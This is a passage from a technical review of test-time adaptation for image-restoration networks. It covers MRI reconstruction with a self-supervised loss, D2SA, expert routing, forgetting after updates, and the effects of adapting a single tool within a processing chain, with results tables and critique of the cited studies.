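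‖y − A f(A†y)‖₁ / ‖y‖₁

where y is the measurements, A the scanning process, A†y a rough reconstruction from the measurements, f the network, and ‖·‖₁ the sum of absolute values. The method works as follows:

1. During training, add this loss to the usual loss against the clean image.
2. When a new scan arrives, set a random part of its measurements aside.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the other measurements.
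4. After each adjustment, check how well the output predicts the measurements set aside, and stop when this gets worse.
5. Reconstruct the image with the adjusted weights.

Without step 4, the network eventually fits the noise in the measurements. The loss doesn't include the frequencies that the scanner skipped, so it can't directly correct what the network fills in there. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues expect the method to work because convolutional networks favour natural-looking images even before training.

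The table gives SSIM for VarNet. The third column is for a network with only the usual training, and the fourth is for one that also had step 1.

| Change of source | No adaptation | Adapted, usual training only | Adapted, full method | Trained on the new source | Minutes per slice, full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knees to brains | 0.8717 | 0.8533 | 0.9315 | 0.9344 | 12.9 |
| New York to Stanford knees | 0.7062 | 0.6026 | 0.7247 | 0.7442 | 1.5 |
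| One contrast to another | 0.8744 | 0.8102 | 0.9084 | 0.9105 | 6.5 |
| 4× to 2× acceleration | 0.8744 | 0.8324 | 0.9203 | 0.9224 | 5.2 |

Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues report that the method closes 87% to 99% of the shift gap across VarNet and the U-Net. They calculate this by comparing the adapted network with one that was trained on the new source but otherwise trained and adapted in the same way. On the Stanford knees, that second VarNet scored 0.7295, below the 0.7442 of an ordinary VarNet trained on the same data. Measured against the ordinary VarNet, the method closes about 49% of the gap on the Stanford knees and 94% to 96% on the other three shifts. The adapted U-Net scored higher than an ordinary U-Net trained on the new source in all four cases. The method clearly works for these shifts, but it left about half of VarNet's gap on the Stanford knees.

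The third column matters most for someone adapting an existing tool. Without the extra loss in training, adaptation made VarNet worse in all four cases and the U-Net worse in two, so running steps 2 to 5 on a downloaded network could easily worsen its results.

Speed is the other obstacle. At 12.9 minutes per slice, a 30-slice brain scan would take almost six and a half hours on one GPU. Training on diverse MRI data adds no processing time when a scan arrives, so engineers who can obtain such data may prefer that approach.

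### Which shifts a self-supervised loss can correct

Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues also analyse a simplified case that extends the single-number denoiser. Suppose each image has 1,000 values, but clean images vary in only 100 directions. The other 900 directions contain only noise, so their average square estimates the noise variance s. If this estimate is 0.01, the best factor is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, even if the denoiser learned a factor of 0.5 from training at s = 1. Their self-supervised loss for this case leads to exactly this correction.

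The correction works because that loss was designed for a change in noise. The researchers note that other shifts may need other losses, and their own attempts support this. Adapting the MRI networks on a denoising task did not make them more robust, and a version with two linked U-Nets closed only 29% of the performance gap between knee and brain scans.

The MRI loss would not help with ordinary denoising, where A leaves the image unchanged and the loss is just the difference between the network's input and output. A network can reduce this loss to zero by returning the noisy image untouched, much as the Gaussian-trained denoiser already returned iPhone photographs almost unchanged.

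Super-resolution is closer to MRI, because shrinking the output should reproduce the input. DL-Net, from the controlled experiments, uses this constraint to adapt. But if the assumed blur is wrong, the adaptation will make the output consistent with the wrong camera model.

### Faster and broader methods

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *D2SA*, try to reduce computation by sharing work among a patient's slices. Their method first adapts the network to all the slices together. A small additional network learns how the average and spread of the patient's data differ from those of the training data, and rescales the main network's features accordingly. The method then refines the adaptation for each slice separately, keeping most of the main network fixed.

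The table gives PSNR in dB and time in minutes per patient. FINE is an earlier method that adapts to a whole batch of slices, and D2SA builds on it here.

| Method | U-Net, knees to brains | Minutes | VarNet, 2× to 4× | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No network, missing measurements set to zero | 24.50 | – | 23.37 | – |
| Network without adaptation | 21.77 | – | 23.04 | – |
| Test-time training (2022) | 27.05 | 42.1 | 28.25 | 137.2 |
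| FINE | 25.98 | 4.9 | 21.39 | 6.2 |
| D2SA, first stage | 26.37 | 5.5 | 25.30 | 7.5 |
| D2SA, both stages | 27.71 | 12.1 | 28.64 | 44.5 |

D2SA is about three times as fast as the 2022 method and scores slightly higher. But it still takes 12 minutes per patient, which may be too slow for a busy scanner, and the tests cover only 10 or 20 patients per distribution shift.

When the acceleration changed, adapting VarNet with FINE lowered its score by 1.65 dB compared with no adaptation. Two other batch methods also lowered the score, one of them by 6.1 dB. Software that adapts automatically therefore needs its own safeguard, such as the measurements set aside in step 4.

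The unadapted networks in this comparison are surprisingly weak. The U-Net had an SSIM of 0.625 on brains, worse than using no network, while the 2022 study reported 0.852 for the same kind of shift. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks as the 2022 study did but selected new test slices, and that change may not be enough to explain so large a difference. The gain in speed is therefore more informative than the size of the improvement over no adaptation.

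Diffusion models can adapt too. Shoushtari and colleagues used only damaged measurements to adjust a mismatched model so that its denoising agreed better with that of a model suited to the new source. This lowered their estimate of the shift and improved reconstructions on several problems. The result also links their shift estimate to actual error, which many detection studies don't do. Zhang and colleagues caution that diffusion-based methods require a lot of computation and tend to overfit small datasets.

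### Routing to the nearest expert

Software can send each image to the expert whose training data it most resembles, instead of changing a model. In *Restoring Without Forgetting*, Ashrafee and Krawczyk (2026) built such a router for noise, blur, rain, haze and low light. All five experts share a denoising network, Restormer, whose weights stay fixed. Each expert except the denoiser adds a set of adapters about 3.6% of the network's size.

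The router computes the average and standard deviation of each feature in an early part of the network, then picks the kind of damage whose typical values are closest. It identified the damage in 79.7% of the artificial test images when it used features from the first stage, and in 58.8% when it used features from the deepest stage. Ashrafee and Krawczyk explain that a restoration network removes damage step by step, so its deeper features retain less evidence of it. The super-resolution networks described earlier did separate kinds of damage in their deep features, possibly because they had not been trained on most of that damage and left it in place.

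The router chose the right expert for 89.5% of 3,465 images from 11 public test sets. More than half of the images came from two blur datasets on which it did well, and the unweighted average over the 11 sets is 85%. The table shows four of the sets.

| Test set | Correctly routed | PSNR with the router | PSNR with the correct expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blur (RealBlur-J) | 93.6% | 26.55 | 26.57 |
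| Haze, outdoor (SOTS) | 72.4% | 25.50 | 27.93 |
| Low light (LOL-v1) | 46.7% | 12.13 | 16.65 |
| Heavy rain (Rain100H) | 100% | 16.92 | 16.92 |

Routing can fail when even the nearest expert was not trained on similar images. In the heavy-rain images, the router recognised rain in every picture, but the rain was heavier than any in the expert's training data, and the results were poor. This router always picks an expert, so it would need a maximum distance beyond which it returns the image untreated or raises an alarm.

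Each test image also had only one kind of damage. In a chain, the router would receive images with several kinds of damage and images that had been partly restored, and its typical values don't describe either type.

### Forgetting after an update

Permanent updates can also make a network worse at earlier tasks as it learns new ones. To measure this, Ashrafee and Krawczyk fine-tuned Restormer on the five kinds of damage one after another, without access to training data from earlier stages. The table shows the results after the last stage. Forgetting is the average drop in performance on the first four kinds of damage, measured from when the network learned each one.

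| Method | Average PSNR on all five (dB) | Forgetting (dB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 13.62 | 22.05 |
| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 12.00 | 14.43 |
| Training to preserve old outputs (LwF) | 17.59 | 3.04 |
| Training on all five together | 26.72 | – |
| Separate adapters | 28.87 | 0 |

On one hazy image, the sequentially fine-tuned network scored a PSNR of 3.78 dB, which is a mean squared error of 0.42 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A flat mid-grey image would have an error of at most 0.25. LwF forgot little but did not learn the new tasks well. Separate adapters completely avoid forgetting, because training a new one changes neither the shared network nor the older adapters.

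These five tasks are very different, so an update for a slightly different camera would probably do less damage. But smaller updates can also do harm. Lin and Heckel's broadly trained MRI network got worse on every other dataset after they fine-tuned it on a single new one. Test-time training doesn't accumulate such losses if the software restores the original weights after each scan.

### Adapting one tool in a chain

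None of these trials puts an adapted tool in a chain and measures the final output. Shankar and Parameswaran quote a rule of thumb from engineers, "changing anything changes everything". The single-number denoiser shows how improving one tool can make the whole chain worse.

Take the pair of denoisers from the section on chains, which trained together and reach the lowest attainable final error. Now suppose an engineer adapts the first denoiser alone to minimize the error of its own output:

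| State of the chain | Factors | Error after the first tool | Final error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained together | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.5 |
| First tool adapted alone | 0.5, 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.543 |

The first tool does better in every test on its own, but the second still filters for the noise that the first used to leave, so it removes more of the signal. Real networks may be less sensitive to the change. But the danger seems real, since dehazing ruined tracking for one of the drone detectors trained partly on foggy images.

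Adapting one tool can help the next if it makes the intermediate images resemble the next tool's training data again. For example, if the tools were trained separately, a denoiser adapted to remove a new camera's grain gives the sharpening model cleaner images, like those it was trained on. The effect depends on whether the later tools adjusted to the original tool's mistakes during training, which is most likely if the tools were trained together or if a recognizer was retrained on restored images.

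Updating a tool also changes the usual inputs to the tools after it. If the second of four tools changes, engineers need to refit the shift detectors for the third and fourth on new intermediate outputs, and recalibrate any conformal bound on the final output. Test-time training changes the tool from scan to scan, but a bound can still hold if the calibration scans go through the same adaptation and come from the same source as the new scans.

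Shankar and Parameswaran recommend recording the inputs and outputs of every component. An engineer can then run the old and new versions of a chain on the same stored images and find the first tool whose output changes unexpectedly. If some of those images have clean references or correct diagnoses, the engineer can compare the final errors to see whether the update helped. The test also needs stored images from the older cameras, or it will miss forgetting.
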